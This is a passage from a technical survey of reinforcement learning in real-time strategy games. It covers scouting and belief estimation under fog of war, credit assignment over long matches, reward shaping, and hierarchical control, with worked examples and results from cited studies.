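From right to left in the formula, the player takes the old belief, guesses the opponent's orders $a_2$, projects the game forward, and gives more weight to the states that best explain the new observation. The term $P(a_2 \mid s)$ is a model of the opponent and accounts for the opponent's hidden plan. The formula is a simplification because the opponent's orders depend on what the opponent has seen, which a complete belief would also cover.

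StarCraft has too many states for any program to store a probability for each one, so practical methods keep a rough substitute, such as an estimated count of enemy soldiers or a vector of numbers inside a neural network.

### What one scout is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. A player thinks the opponent will rush with probability 0.3. A scout sees a barracks with probability 0.8 if a rush is coming and 0.1 otherwise. If it sees one, Bayes' rule gives

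$$P(\text{rush} \mid \text{seen}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.24}{0.31} \approx 0.77$$

If the scout sees no barracks, the chance of a rush falls to $0.06 / 0.69 \approx 0.09$, because the scout would probably have found one if a rush were coming.

The value of the scout depends on what the player does with the report. Suppose the player either defends or grows the economy, with these chances of winning:

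| | Opponent rushes | Opponent doesn't rush |
|---|---|---|
| **Player defends** | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **Player grows** | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without a scout, growing wins 48% of matches and defending wins 46%, so the player should grow. With a scout, the player can defend after a sighting and grow otherwise, which wins

$$0.24 \times 0.6 + 0.07 \times 0.4 + 0.06 \times 0.2 + 0.63 \times 0.6 = 0.562$$

The scout therefore adds about 8 percentage points, minus the effect of the lost mining. Knowing for certain whether a rush was coming would add 12.

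A learning agent has trouble discovering this. Suppose it has settled on always growing, and sending a scout lowers its chance of winning by 2 percentage points through lost income. If it defends after a sighting with probability $q$, scouting changes its chance of winning by $0.082q - 0.02$. This change is negative until $q$ reaches about 0.24, so at first the updates make the agent scout less. But it can only learn to defend after a sighting if it sends scouts, and if it scouts in 5% of matches, it gets a sighting in fewer than 2% of all matches. Scouting and defending after a sighting depend on each other, like the choices of the two soldiers who had to shoot the same target.

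The scout also has to reach the enemy. A worker that picks one of four directions at random at each step has about a one-in-a-million chance of walking ten cells straight towards it.

Some designers have written scouting rules by hand. *TStarBots* (2018) describes a module that sends out workers or Overlords (slow flying units) and can spot the massed troops that precede a rush. The agent in *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained by self-play without fog. For matches with fog, its designers added a scripted scouting module and a network that predicts where enemy units are.

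### Estimating the enemy army with explicit probabilities

Real scouts see less than the scout in the example. In 509 recorded StarCraft matches, Hostetler and colleagues found that players scouted an existing Robotics Facility 37% of the time and an existing Robotics Support Bay only 18% of the time. If a player thinks a building is 30% likely to exist and would see it 18% of the time if it did, failing to see it lowers the estimate only to 26%. *Clear the Fog* (2018) notes that scouts also often die before they can give a full picture.

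Hostetler and colleagues built a probability model that takes this into account. A hidden strategy, which can change every 30 seconds, determines what the opponent produces, and the units produced add up to a total for each type. What the player sees depends on these totals and on scouting effort, measured as the share of the enemy's main base and nearest expansion that the player has viewed. The program follows many possible strategy histories and gives more weight to those that fit the observations well.

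In one match, a scout saw a Robotics Facility about three minutes in. The model then gave some probability to both an Observatory, the usual next building, and a Support Bay, with the Observatory more likely. Two minutes later, a scout saw a Support Bay. The estimated probability of a Reaver, a powerful unit that a transport can drop among the enemy's workers, rose sharply, and the opponent built one about half a minute later. The researchers chose this match partly because the scouting was unusually good. Across all matches, the model estimated the numbers of basic soldiers better than averages from past games did, but it was worse at estimating workers, which nearly everyone builds at the same pace.

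This model only observes. microPhantom, a program for MicroRTS by Florian Richoux, uses its estimates to decide which soldiers to train. In MicroRTS, heavy soldiers are effective against light ones, light against ranged, and ranged against heavy, so the best choice depends on the enemy's army. In *MICROPHANTOM* (2020), Richoux gives the probability that an unseen enemy soldier is of type $t$ as

$$P(t) = \frac{1 + 2 \times \mathrm{obs}(t) + \mathrm{past}(t)}{\text{total}}$$

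Here $\mathrm{obs}(t)$ counts the enemies of that type now in view, $\mathrm{past}(t)$ counts those seen earlier and not known to be dead, and dividing by the total makes the three probabilities add up to 1. If the program sees two light soldiers and saw one heavy soldier earlier, the numerators are 5 for light, 2 for heavy and 1 for ranged, so the probabilities are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125.

The program also estimates how much the enemy has mined and subtracts the cost of everything it has seen. It fills the remaining budget with soldiers sampled from these probabilities to form one guess at the whole army. It repeats this many times and looks for a production plan that does well across the guesses.

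How it weighs good and bad outcomes depends on the match. It becomes optimistic when it has destroyed clearly more than it has lost, and pessimistic in the opposite case. The pessimistic setting replaces the probability $p$ of doing at least a certain amount better with

$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(2p - 1.3)}}$$

A 50% chance of a better outcome then counts as only about 5%, so the program tends to choose plans that work even against the worst army it is likely to face.

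Richoux tested microPhantom against POLightRush, a scripted bot. microPhantom scored 73.25 out of 100 on six basic maps, with draws counting half. An otherwise identical version that chose its soldiers at random scored 61.75. With 600 matches each, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But random production is a weak baseline, and a simple rule such as "counter whatever is in view" might have produced much of the same gain.

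An earlier version, POAdaptive, estimated the enemy army from 800 recorded matches and updated the estimate with what it observed. It scored between 42.9 and 44.9, compared with 40 for random production, a difference that could be due to chance. Richoux suspected that the recordings did not match the current opponent's strategy. POAdaptive still won the partially observable track of the MicroRTS competition in 2018 and 2019. Its strongest rival both times was POLightRush, a simple script. Antuori and Richoux (2019) describe POAdaptive's method in *Constrained optimization under uncertainty for decision-making problems*.

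### Memory and predictions learned from data

A recurrent network builds its own summary of the past. At each step it combines its previous memory $z_t$ with its latest action and observation:

$$z_{t+1} = U(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

A common type of recurrent network is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which learns what to keep and what to discard. Training encourages it to keep information that helps the agent win, but $z_t$ need not be a belief.

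In *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft*, Gehring, Ju and colleagues (2018) used an LSTM to choose among 25 scripted build orders, which are plans for what to build and when to attack. Every five seconds, the network received counts of units and resources and estimated the chance of winning with each build order. The program won about 88% of matches against its training opponents, compared with 79% without switching build orders. Against a version of the bot Locutus not used in training, switching raised the win rate from 39% to between 58% and 64%, depending on the variant.

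These gains show the value of changing plans, but they don't isolate the effect of memory, because every network had an LSTM. A closer test compared networks that received only the enemy units in view with networks that also received a hand-coded list of units seen earlier. The list added about one point against familiar opponents and gave no consistent gain against new ones. Either the LSTM already remembered the useful sightings, or earlier sightings mattered little for this choice.

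The network in *Macro action selection with deep reinforcement learning in StarCraft* (2018) also used an LSTM to deal with the fog. It won 83% of its matches against the bots from the 2017 AIIDE competition, all of which it had trained against. It then placed 11th of 25 in the 2018 competition.

A learner can also practise guessing what the fog hides. During training, the game engine can supply the true enemy army, so the network can learn to predict it as an extra task. The hope is that a memory good enough for this prediction will also be good for playing. Gehring and colleagues added such a task, but the win rate against familiar bots went only from 87.8% to 87.9% without the hand-coded list and from 88.6% to 88.8% with it, and both changes are within the noise. The network's predictions followed the true numbers quite well in two sample matches, so it could estimate the hidden army,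 but it did not win more often.

Predictions can also feed directly into a program's decisions. In *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games*, Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues (2018) trained a "defogger" on about 65,000 human StarCraft matches. It predicts how many units of each type are in each coarse square of the map, now or up to 30 seconds ahead. They scored it by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the hidden units and raises few false alarms. For hidden units five seconds ahead, the defogger scored 0.47 and the best simple memory rule scored 0.27. Predicting which types of building the enemy owned was easier, with the defogger scoring 0.95 and the best rule 0.89.

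They then gave the predictions to a scripted bot that won 61% of its matches with normal vision. They changed none of its rules. The table shows its win rate in percent, depending on which decisions used the extra information:

| Source of information | Where and when to fight | What to build | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state, no fog | 57 | 66 | 72 |
| Prediction of the present | 57 | 62 | 59 |
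| Prediction 5 seconds ahead | 61 | 66 | 61 |
| Prediction 30 seconds ahead | 50 | 59 | 49 |

For decisions about what to build, the five-second prediction was as useful as the true state. With 1,820 matches per setting, the 5-point gain is about three standard errors, although it is the best result from three prediction settings. Rough estimates suit production better than battles because errors in the estimated size of the enemy army tend to even out over time. In a battle, an estimate that is too low makes the army attack, and if the estimate then jumps up, the army retreats and loses soldiers for nothing. Even the true state hurt performance when only the battle decisions used it, probably because the designers had tuned those rules for play with fog.

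None of this gives an agent a reason to go and look. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, observed that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively in its published matches. Their own agent, ROA-Star, receives a summary of the opponent's likely strategy from a prediction network trained on human matches. It also earns a reward when its predictions improve. If $H(t)$ is the prediction error at time $t$, the reward is

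$$r_t = \max\Big(H(t) - \min_{t < t' < t+30\,\text{s}} H(t'),\; 0\Big)$$

When a scout finds a hidden building, the prediction becomes more accurate, so the agent earns this reward even if it doesn't yet know how to respond. This removes the obstacle in the worked example, where scouting didn't help the agent until it had learned to use the information.

Huang, Wu and colleagues compared their own replica of AlphaStar with a version that had both additions. The new version found newly built enemy buildings sooner and won more often against all four opponents with fixed strategies. The win rate rose by between 6 and 10 percentage points against three of them, and from 22% to 52% against the fourth, which relied on soldiers that teleport short distances. The experiment added the summary and the reward together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

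### Seeing everything in training only

Actor-critic methods can also use the hidden state by giving it to the critic during training, while the actor receives only its own history. The finished agent needs only the actor, so it can play without seeing the hidden state. AlphaStar did this with its value network.

In the worked example, a critic that sees through the fog makes the agent's updates less noisy. The agent always grows and never scouts. A critic that can't see through the fog estimates its chance of winning at 48%. When a rush beats the agent, the result is far below this estimate, and the update makes all the agent's orders less likely, including good ones. A critic that sees the rush coming estimates the chance at 20%, so the loss is closer to its estimate and the update contains less noise.

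The critic still needs the agent's history as well as the state. Two matches can be in identical states after a scout dies, even if one scout died before reaching the enemy base and the other died just after seeing a barracks. The agent has more information in the second match and should win more often, but a critic given only the state rates both matches the same and gives the agent no credit for what it learned. As Lambrechts and colleagues recount, earlier research showed that such critics give biased updates and that adding the history corrects the bias.

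They also prove a limit on the learning error of critics with and without the state. The limit for the critic without the state contains extra terms for aliasing, so the hidden state should help most when the agent's memory is poor. The proof covers only linear critics with a fixed rule for updating memory. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, found that giving the critic well-chosen parts of the hidden state matched or beat giving it the full state in their tests. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) notes that the benefit of using the hidden state still lacks a detailed explanation for methods that also learn to predict the environment.

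In MicroRTS, Manandhar and Banerjee (2024), in *Reinforcement actor-critic learning as a rehearsal in MicroRTS*, compared three agents that learned by playing microPhantom:

- an ordinary actor-critic agent;
- an agent whose critic also received the opponent's observations and actions;
- a "rehearsal" agent with the same critic and a network that predicted the opponent's observations from the agent's own. This agent also earned a bonus for reaching situations where the prediction was more certain.

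All three agents began with a policy that imitated matches between two leading bots, then played 5,500 matches on each of four maps. The ordinary agent lost most of what it had learned by imitation before it began to recover. The other two did much better, and the rehearsal agent learned fastest. Its lead was smaller when the researchers counted only wins, because part of its advantage came from holding better positions in drawn matches.

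The bonus was meant to encourage scouting. The rehearsal agent became steadily quicker at getting a unit close to the enemy base, but arriving earlier was not reliably associated with better results. An agent can also earn the bonus without scouting, by steering the match into familiar situations where the enemy is easy to predict. The result also depends on the starting policy, since the researchers' early attempts from random settings learned very slowly. On two maps, the best rehearsal agent lost badly to a bot that rushes with workers, which it had not faced in training.

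### Predicting the next five seconds

Unlike the defogger, a *world model* takes the player's planned orders into account when predicting how a match will continue, so an agent can compare plans before acting. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called StarWM, a language model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 50,000 short stretches of play. Given a text description of what the player sees and the planned orders, it writes a prediction of what the player will see five seconds later.

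The researchers compared it with simply copying the current observation. Lower numbers are better:

| Prediction | Copying the current view | StarWM |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals (relative error) | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Progress of construction and training (percentage points) | 24.81 | 0.43 |
| Positions of own units and buildings | 8.37 | 3.46 |
| Positions of visible enemy units and buildings | 16.13 | 18.09 |

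StarWM predicts the player's own side well, since that depends mostly on known rules and orders, but it predicts enemy positions less accurately than copying does. If an enemy group could go left or right, a model that predicts a single future will often be wrong, while a belief would keep both possibilities. Giving the model two earlier observations helped only slightly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that better predictions will need stronger memory and explicit modelling of beliefs. StarWM also predicts only what the player will see, so even a perfect version would leave out an army that stayed hidden.

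StarWM still helped an agent play. A larger language model proposed orders, StarWM predicted the result, and the larger model could then revise its orders. Against three levels of StarCraft II's built-in AI, the win rate rose from 20% to 50%, from 25% to 40% and from 20% to 50%. Each figure comes from only 20 matches, and the game paused while the models worked. The agent also spent its income better and ran into the limit on army size less often, so much of the improvement may come from better economic planning, which has little to do with the fog.

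### Bluffing and mixed strategies

The methods so far estimate what the opponent is doing, but the opponent can exploit them. In the worked example, the sighting is informative because an opponent who isn't rushing shows a barracks only 10% of the time. Suppose this opponent bluffs by building one barracks where the scout will see it, raising that figure to 80%. The chance of a rush then stays at 30% after a sighting. A player who keeps defending after every sighting now wins 46.4% of matches instead of 56.2%, which is worse than the 48% they would win by never scouting.

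*STARDATA* (2017), which introduced the dataset of human matches used to train the defogger, lists hiding one's own strategy among the problems of partial information and notes that professionals handle these problems well. The experiments described above measure how well programs work out what the fog hides, but none tests whether a program has learned to use the fog to deceive opponents.

A player can also be too predictable without any bluffing. Leave the scout out and use the same table of winning chances. If the player always grows, the opponent can rush every time and hold the player to 20%. If the player always defends, the opponent never rushes, and the player wins 40%. A *mixed strategy* chooses between plans at random. Defending in two thirds of matches wins 46.7% whether the opponent rushes or not:

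$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.6 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.2 = \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.4 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.6 \approx 0.467$$

The player must choose a plan at random once and then follow it. An agent that chose again between defending and expanding every few seconds would do neither properly. To mix plans well, a policy that samples its orders at random therefore needs memory to keep later orders consistent with the plan it has begun.

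Training against a single opponent gives an agent no reason to learn any of this. *SMAC-Hard* (2024) reports that agents in a popular set of StarCraft II battles learned to exploit one scripted opponent's weaknesses, and it replaces that script with a mixture of strategies. League training can teach an agent to adapt. For example, the main agent in *TStarBot-X* (2020) countered flying Mutalisks with large numbers of Hydralisks, which can shoot them down.

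Human experts are a harder test of predictability because they study an opponent between matches. Huang, Wu and colleagues had three professionals play 20 matches each against ROA-Star, with time to watch recordings and try new strategies. ROA-Star took an early lead against all three, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played, and it finished with 10, 12 and 10 wins. The researchers see this as a sign of a robust mixed strategy, since nobody found a plan that beat it every time. The falling win rate also suggests that the professionals had found habits they could exploit, and 20 matches may have been too few to show how much they could gain from them.

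## How does an agent learn to invest when the result comes thousands of steps later?

A player has to divide income between workers and soldiers, usually without knowing when the enemy will attack.

### Workers or soldiers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, each player starts with 4 workers. Workers and soldiers cost 50 minerals each and appear as soon as the player pays for them. A worker gathers 1 mineral per second, so it pays for itself after 50 seconds. If an attack comes sooner, the player would have done better to buy soldiers.

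Each worker earns the price of another one every 50 seconds, so a player who buys only workers has $4e^{t/50}$ of them after $t$ seconds. If the player switches entirely to soldiers at time $s$, the size of the army at a later time $T$ is

$$N(T) = 4e^{s/50} \times \frac{T-s}{50}$$

This is largest when $s = T - 50$. A player who knew when the battle would happen would therefore buy workers until 50 seconds before it, because a worker bought later can't earn back its price in time.

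| Plan | After 50 seconds | After 150 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers only | 4 soldiers, 4 workers | 12 soldiers, 4 workers |
| Workers for 100 seconds, then soldiers | 0 soldiers, 11 workers | 30 soldiers, 30 workers |
| Workers only | 0 soldiers, 11 workers | 0 soldiers, 80 workers |

A player who buys only workers loses to any attack, while one who buys only soldiers can win at 50 seconds. But if the opponent survives until 150 seconds, the player's 12 soldiers face 30. The mixed plan prepares best for a battle at 150 seconds but loses to an attack at 50. Scouting makes it safer. If four attackers need 20 seconds to cross the map and the player sees them leave, 11 workers can earn about 220 minerals in that time, enough for four defenders.

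Castles in Generals.io pose the same problem. Taking a neutral castle uses up 40 to 50 soldiers. The castle then produces one soldier every other turn, so the player needs 80 to 100 turns, or 40 to 50 seconds, to recover them. Until then the player is weaker and, as Straka and colleagues note, has to pick a moment when the opponent can't take advantage. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (Straka and Schmid, 2025) shows a position in which one player has taken two castles and is two moves from losing the base.

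An investment can also fail because the enemy destroys it. The best agent that Huang and colleagues trained in MicroRTS had most trouble with a bot called Droplet, which usually won by destroying the agent's first barracks. The agent kept trying to build another until it ran out of resources. When the first barracks survived, the agent usually won.

### Tracing a win back to its causes

To learn when a worker is worth buying, an agent has to connect the purchase with a result that comes much later. This is the *credit assignment* problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, a win 80 decisions away counts for about 0.45 of its full value. At 4,000 decisions, that falls to about $3.5 \times 10^{-18}$, so the discounted return is practically the same whether the agent wins or loses.

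Discounting can even make a good investment look like a loss. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each mineral gathered, pays 1 for each mineral spent, and decides at every frame. At 24 frames per second, the worker in the example brings in 1/24 of a mineral per frame. If it lives forever, its discounted earnings are

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 0.99^k \times \frac{1}{24} = \frac{99}{24} \approx 4.1$$

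This is far less than a worker's price of 50, so the agent would never buy one. If the agent decided once per second instead, the worker would be worth 99 under the same discount, and the agent would buy it.

Even without discounting, the learning signal is noisy, because a single win or loss reveals little about any one of 4,000 decisions. Suppose an extra worker raises the chance of winning from about 50% to 51%. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 20,000 matches with the worker and 20,000 without.

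### Deciding less often

Frame skip, the number of ticks between two decisions, shortens the chain. A 25-minute StarCraft match lasts 36,000 frames, which gives these figures for a discount of 0.99:

| Ticks between decisions | Decisions per match | Weight of the final win at the start | Longest wait before reacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | $10^{-157}$ | 0.04 seconds |
| 9 | 4,000 | $3.5 \times 10^{-18}$ | 0.4 seconds |
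| 24 | 1,500 | $2.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1 second |
| 450 | 80 | 0.45 | 19 seconds |

No single decision interval suits both the economy and combat. An agent that decides every 19 seconds can plan an economy but is too slow to fight a battle, where a soldier may need a new order every second.

Skipping ticks between decisions does little harm when units are still carrying out their last order. *Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes a version of MicroRTS in which moving, harvesting and returning resources each take 10 ticks. The software skips 9 ticks after each order, so the unit has finished by the next decision. But Huang and colleagues report that an attack in MicroRTS takes only 5 ticks, so with the same skip an attacking soldier would stand idle for half the time between decisions.

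### Longer returns and higher discounts

An agent doesn't have to wait for the final result if its value function can already tell a good position from a bad one. A *multi-step return* adds up the rewards of the next $n$ decisions and lets the value function stand in for the rest of the match:

$$G_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

Once the value function gives higher values to positions with more workers, buying a worker earns credit within a few decisions, but learning those values takes time. With one-step returns ($n = 1$), information about a win moves back one decision each time the agent learns from the match, so it takes 4,000 passes to reach the start of a match with 4,000 decisions. With $n = 20$, it takes 200. Longer returns depend less on a value function that may still be wrong, but they include more noise from later events.

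Most agents trained with PPO use *generalised advantage estimation*, which blends returns of all lengths. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls the blend, and the weight of later prediction errors shrinks by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ per decision. Huang and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, which gives an effective length of $1/(1 - 0.9405)$, or about 17 decisions. Straka and colleagues used $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, which gives 10 turns, but their practice matches averaged about 730 turns. Their agent therefore depended on its value function to link early investments to wins.

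OpenAI Five, which plays the team battle game Dota 2, used a discount factor of $1 - 1/6300$, or about 0.99984. According to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), it learned to play hour-long matches although the training signal for its memory ran back through only 16 decisions, or 2.1 seconds. At that rate, 6,300 decisions take about 14 minutes. At the start of an average 40-minute match, the reward for winning at the end is multiplied by about 0.055, compared with $10^{-80}$ at a discount factor of 0.99. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the system beat the world champions in April 2019, after months of training on thousands of graphics processors. Such a high discount factor also makes the updates noisier, because each decision is credited or blamed for more of what follows.

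### Easier matches and human examples

An agent that has never won has no reward to trace back to its earlier moves. In Generals.io, an untrained network almost never captures an enemy base 17 or more steps away, and Straka and colleagues found that training directly on such maps didn't work. They instead used a *curriculum*, a series of increasingly difficult tasks. The bases started 2 to 6 cells apart, and the distance grew over five stages to between 17 and 28. The agent moved up a stage when it won at least 60% of 512 test matches against an opponent that moved at random.

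With bases so close together, a match can end before a castle has been worth building, so the agent probably learns to attack in the early stages and can learn to invest only as matches get longer. Other curricula change the opponent instead of the map. Experiments in Mini-RTS, a small research game, have varied frame skip, return length and curriculum.

Imitation is another way to avoid the problem. Human players already invest, so a network trained to predict their next move learns to invest without having to connect the investment to a later reward. Training began with human matches for both AlphaStar and Straka and Schmid's agent. Straka and Schmid collected 347,000 recorded matches but kept only 16,320, discarding very long matches, old versions of the game and matches without a highly rated player. Their agent did better with this smaller set than with a larger, lower-quality one.

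After three hours of imitation, the agent could beat mediocre players, but its play was narrow and easy to exploit. A version that continued with self-play beat the version trained only by imitation in 68.8% of 2,000 matches. Imitation shows an agent what people did in the positions they reached, but an agent that makes different mistakes soon reaches other positions.

### Rewards for progress

A shaped reward pays the agent for useful steps on the way to a win. The table shows the rewards that Huang and colleagues used in Gym-μRTS, next to those in a newer MicroRTS agent by Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*:

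| Event | Huang and colleagues | Leenders and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Win | +10 | +10 |
| Loss | −10 | −10 |
| Harvesting a resource | +1 | +0.3 |
| Returning a resource to base | 0 | +0.3 |
| Producing a worker | +1 | 0 |
| Constructing a building | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Ordering a valid attack | +1 | +0.6 |
| Producing a combat unit | +4 | +0.5 |

Huang and colleagues chose their reward weights by hand with very little tuning. A draw gives a reward of 0. The agent receives each reward when the action begins, so it is rewarded for an attack even if the attack achieves nothing.

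These rewards solve the problem of delay, since a worker earns a point immediately, but they also give the agent a second goal. Ten harvested resources are worth as much as a win if rewards aren't discounted, and with Huang and colleagues' discount of 0.99, a win more than about 230 decisions away is worth less than harvesting one resource now.

An invented pair of matches shows how the two goals can come apart. One agent harvests 30 resources, produces 3 workers and 5 combat units, orders 10 attacks and wins. Another harvests 40, produces 3 workers and 7 combat units, orders 12 attacks and loses. Ignoring buildings and the discount, their returns are

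$$30 + 3 + 20 + 10 + 10 = 73 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 40 + 3 + 28 + 12 - 10 = 73$$

Huang and colleagues repeated each training experiment with four random starting settings. The runs usually ended with nearly the same shaped return, but their records of wins and losses could differ drastically. GridNet, which gives orders to every cell at once, earned a much higher shaped return than the method that commands units one by one. It built more barracks and soldiers and harvested with three workers, but its record of wins and losses was about the same. A rising shaped return is therefore weak evidence that an agent is getting better at winning. Leenders and colleagues likewise warn that their shaped reward may rank policies differently than win rate does.

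Shaping can also distort the timing of investment. In one of Huang and Ontañón's tasks, the agent had to build as many combat units as possible. The shaped reward gave 1 point for harvesting a resource, 1 for returning it and 7 for building a combat unit. The agent learned to build combat units only after it had gathered all the resources, which would leave it defenceless against an early attack.

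Their remedy, *action guidance*, trains two policies on the same matches. A helper learns from the shaped reward, while the main agent learns only from the true one. At first the helper chooses 95% of the actions, so the main agent trains on matches in which rewards occur. The helper's share then falls to zero. The table shows average scores over ten runs, and the last column ranges from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The guided agents also skipped updates from batches that contained no reward.

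| Training | Combat units built | Result against a mostly random bot |
|---|---|---|
| True reward only | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Action guidance, short schedule | 9.48 | −0.05 |
| Action guidance, long schedule | 6.96 | 0.52 |

With the short schedule, the main agent learned to harvest and build soldiers at the same time. With the long one, it did best in the full match but went back to gathering first in the building task. Neither schedule worked well for both tasks, and the opponent was a weak, mostly random bot. The experiment therefore shows that the method can help, but not how to tune it.

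### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Shaping changes the best policy when an agent can earn more by collecting the extra rewards than by pursuing the real goal. In one early experiment, an agent that was supposed to ride a bicycle to a target rode in circles to collect the same bonus repeatedly. An agent in Gym-μRTS could similarly earn a second point by replacing a worker it had lost.

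Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and rewards the agent for changes in it:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a match of $T$ steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except at the two ends. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows, the total comes to

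$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent's policy doesn't affect the starting state. If the potential is zero at the end of every match, the agent's total reward changes by the same amount whatever it does, so the best policy stays the best. This holds however the opponent plays, so a best response to any opponent remains a best response.

Suppose the potential is 0.1 per worker and there is no discount. The agent gains 0.1 when it buys a worker and loses 0.1 when the worker dies or when the match ends and the potential drops to zero. This encourages the agent to invest early, but the shaping rewards for each worker sum to zero by the end of the match. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that the guarantee requires the potential to be zero at the end. Otherwise, the agent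 would keep 0.1 for each surviving worker even after a loss.

Individual steps around a loop can still earn positive rewards, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but looping can't raise the total. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy in some environment. It might not in a particular game, but a designer would have to know more about that game to be sure.

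Straka and Schmid used a potential based on the player's land $L$, army $A$ and castles $C$ compared with the enemy's:

$$\Phi(s) = \frac{1}{c}\left(0.3 \ln\frac{L}{L_{\text{enemy}}} + 0.3 \ln\frac{A}{A_{\text{enemy}}} + 0.4 \ln\frac{C}{C_{\text{enemy}}}\right)$$

The constant $c$ keeps each term between −1 and 1. Suppose both sides have 100 soldiers and one castle, and the agent uses 45 soldiers to build a second castle. Leaving out $c$ and the small change in land, the army term falls by 0.18 and the castle term rises by 0.28, so the agent earns a reward immediately. If both sides have only 60 soldiers, the army term falls by 0.42 and the same investment earns a penalty. The potential rewards investment when the agent has enough soldiers to spare, but it doesn't account for whether an attack is coming.

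The shaped agent won 71.9% of its matches against an agent trained without shaping, which had become too aggressive and spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking. This result is consistent with the theorem that both reward schemes have the same best policies, because neither agent had found one of those policies. Shaping changed what the shaped agent learned in the time available.

The advantage of reward shaping shrinks with more training. Straka and colleagues compared four runs that used shaping with four that used only wins and losses. After 24 hours, the shaped agents led by 150 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 70% of matches. After 48 hours, they led by 90 points, or about 63%. The team's final agent used no shaping and trained on roughly ten times as many frames as the agents in this comparison. It beat Straka and Schmid's older, shaped agent in 22 of 23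 matches, but it also had a different network and nearly 19 times as many GPU-hours of training, so the score doesn't show that shaping weakened the older agent.

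## Does splitting play into strategy, tactics and unit control help?

Managing an economy and fighting a battle require decisions at different intervals. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning* handles both by having an upper level make a few long-lasting choices, which lower levels turn into moves.

### One order, from commander to soldier

Suppose an agent with twelve soldiers decides to attack the enemy's eastern base. The durations here are invented:

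| Command level | Decision | Lasts about |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Attack the eastern base | 40 seconds |
| Group tactics | Gather below the ramp, then go up together | 10 seconds |
| Single unit | Soldier 7 steps north, shoots the nearest defender and steps back | 1 second |

Splitting play into levels means the top policy can choose to attack the eastern base without modeling which soldier shoots first, while a lower policy moves each soldier without information about why that base was chosen. The top policy also makes fewer decisions. In a game that runs at 24 frames per second, it acts once every 40 seconds, or once for every 960 decisions made by a policy that acts at every frame.

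Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave such long actions a standard form in 1999, the *option*. It has three parts:

- a start condition, the set of states in which the agent may choose the option. Here, the agent must know where the base is and have at least eight soldiers;
- an inner policy, which gives the orders while the option runs;
- a stopping condition, the probability $\beta(s)$ that the option ends in state $s$. Here it is 1 once the base is destroyed or fewer than four soldiers remain, and 0 otherwise.

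The inner policy can itself choose among shorter options, which adds another level. A single move is an option that ends after one step.

Because options differ in length, their values have to account for time. If option $o$ starts in state $s_t$ and runs for $k$ steps, its value is

$$Q(s_t, o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s_{t+k}, o')\Big]$$

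This is a multi-step return whose length depends on the option, so each update carries the reward for a win back across a whole option instead of a single step.

The agent has to discount rewards by elapsed time, not by the number of orders. Suppose a siege takes 40 seconds and earns 3 points at the end, while a raid takes 10 seconds and earns 1. Four raids take as long as one siege and earn 4 points, so raiding is better. With a discount of 0.99 per second, an endless series of raids is worth about 9.5 points and an endless series of sieges about 6.1. With a discount of 0.99 per order, the raids would be worth about 100 and the sieges about 300, so the agent would choose the sieges.

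### Partial programs and scripts

In the earliest systems, people wrote most of the hierarchy. Huang and Ontañón recount how Marthi and colleagues applied concurrent hierarchical Q-learning to Wargus, a version of Warcraft II, in 2005. "Concurrent" means that several tasks ran at once for different units. The programmer listed the tasks in a partial program, written in the language Alisp, and left some choices open. Q-learning then made those choices by estimating the value of each option from experience. The system did significantly better than a flat version, which had no hierarchy.

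Other researchers kept the lower level fully scripted and used search to choose the scripts. In Portfolio Greedy Search, which Churchill and Buro published in 2013, each unit follows one script from a small hand-written set, which might include attacking the nearest enemy or shooting and then backing away. For each unit in turn, the search keeps the script that does best in simulation. With two scripts per unit, ten units have only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and one pass tries 20 of them.

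Leenders and colleagues list several later variants. One assigns a script to each type of unit, and another frees a few selected units from their scripts so the search can control them directly. The second addresses the main weakness of scripts, which is that a unit can do only what its scripts contain.

### Macro-actions in StarCraft II

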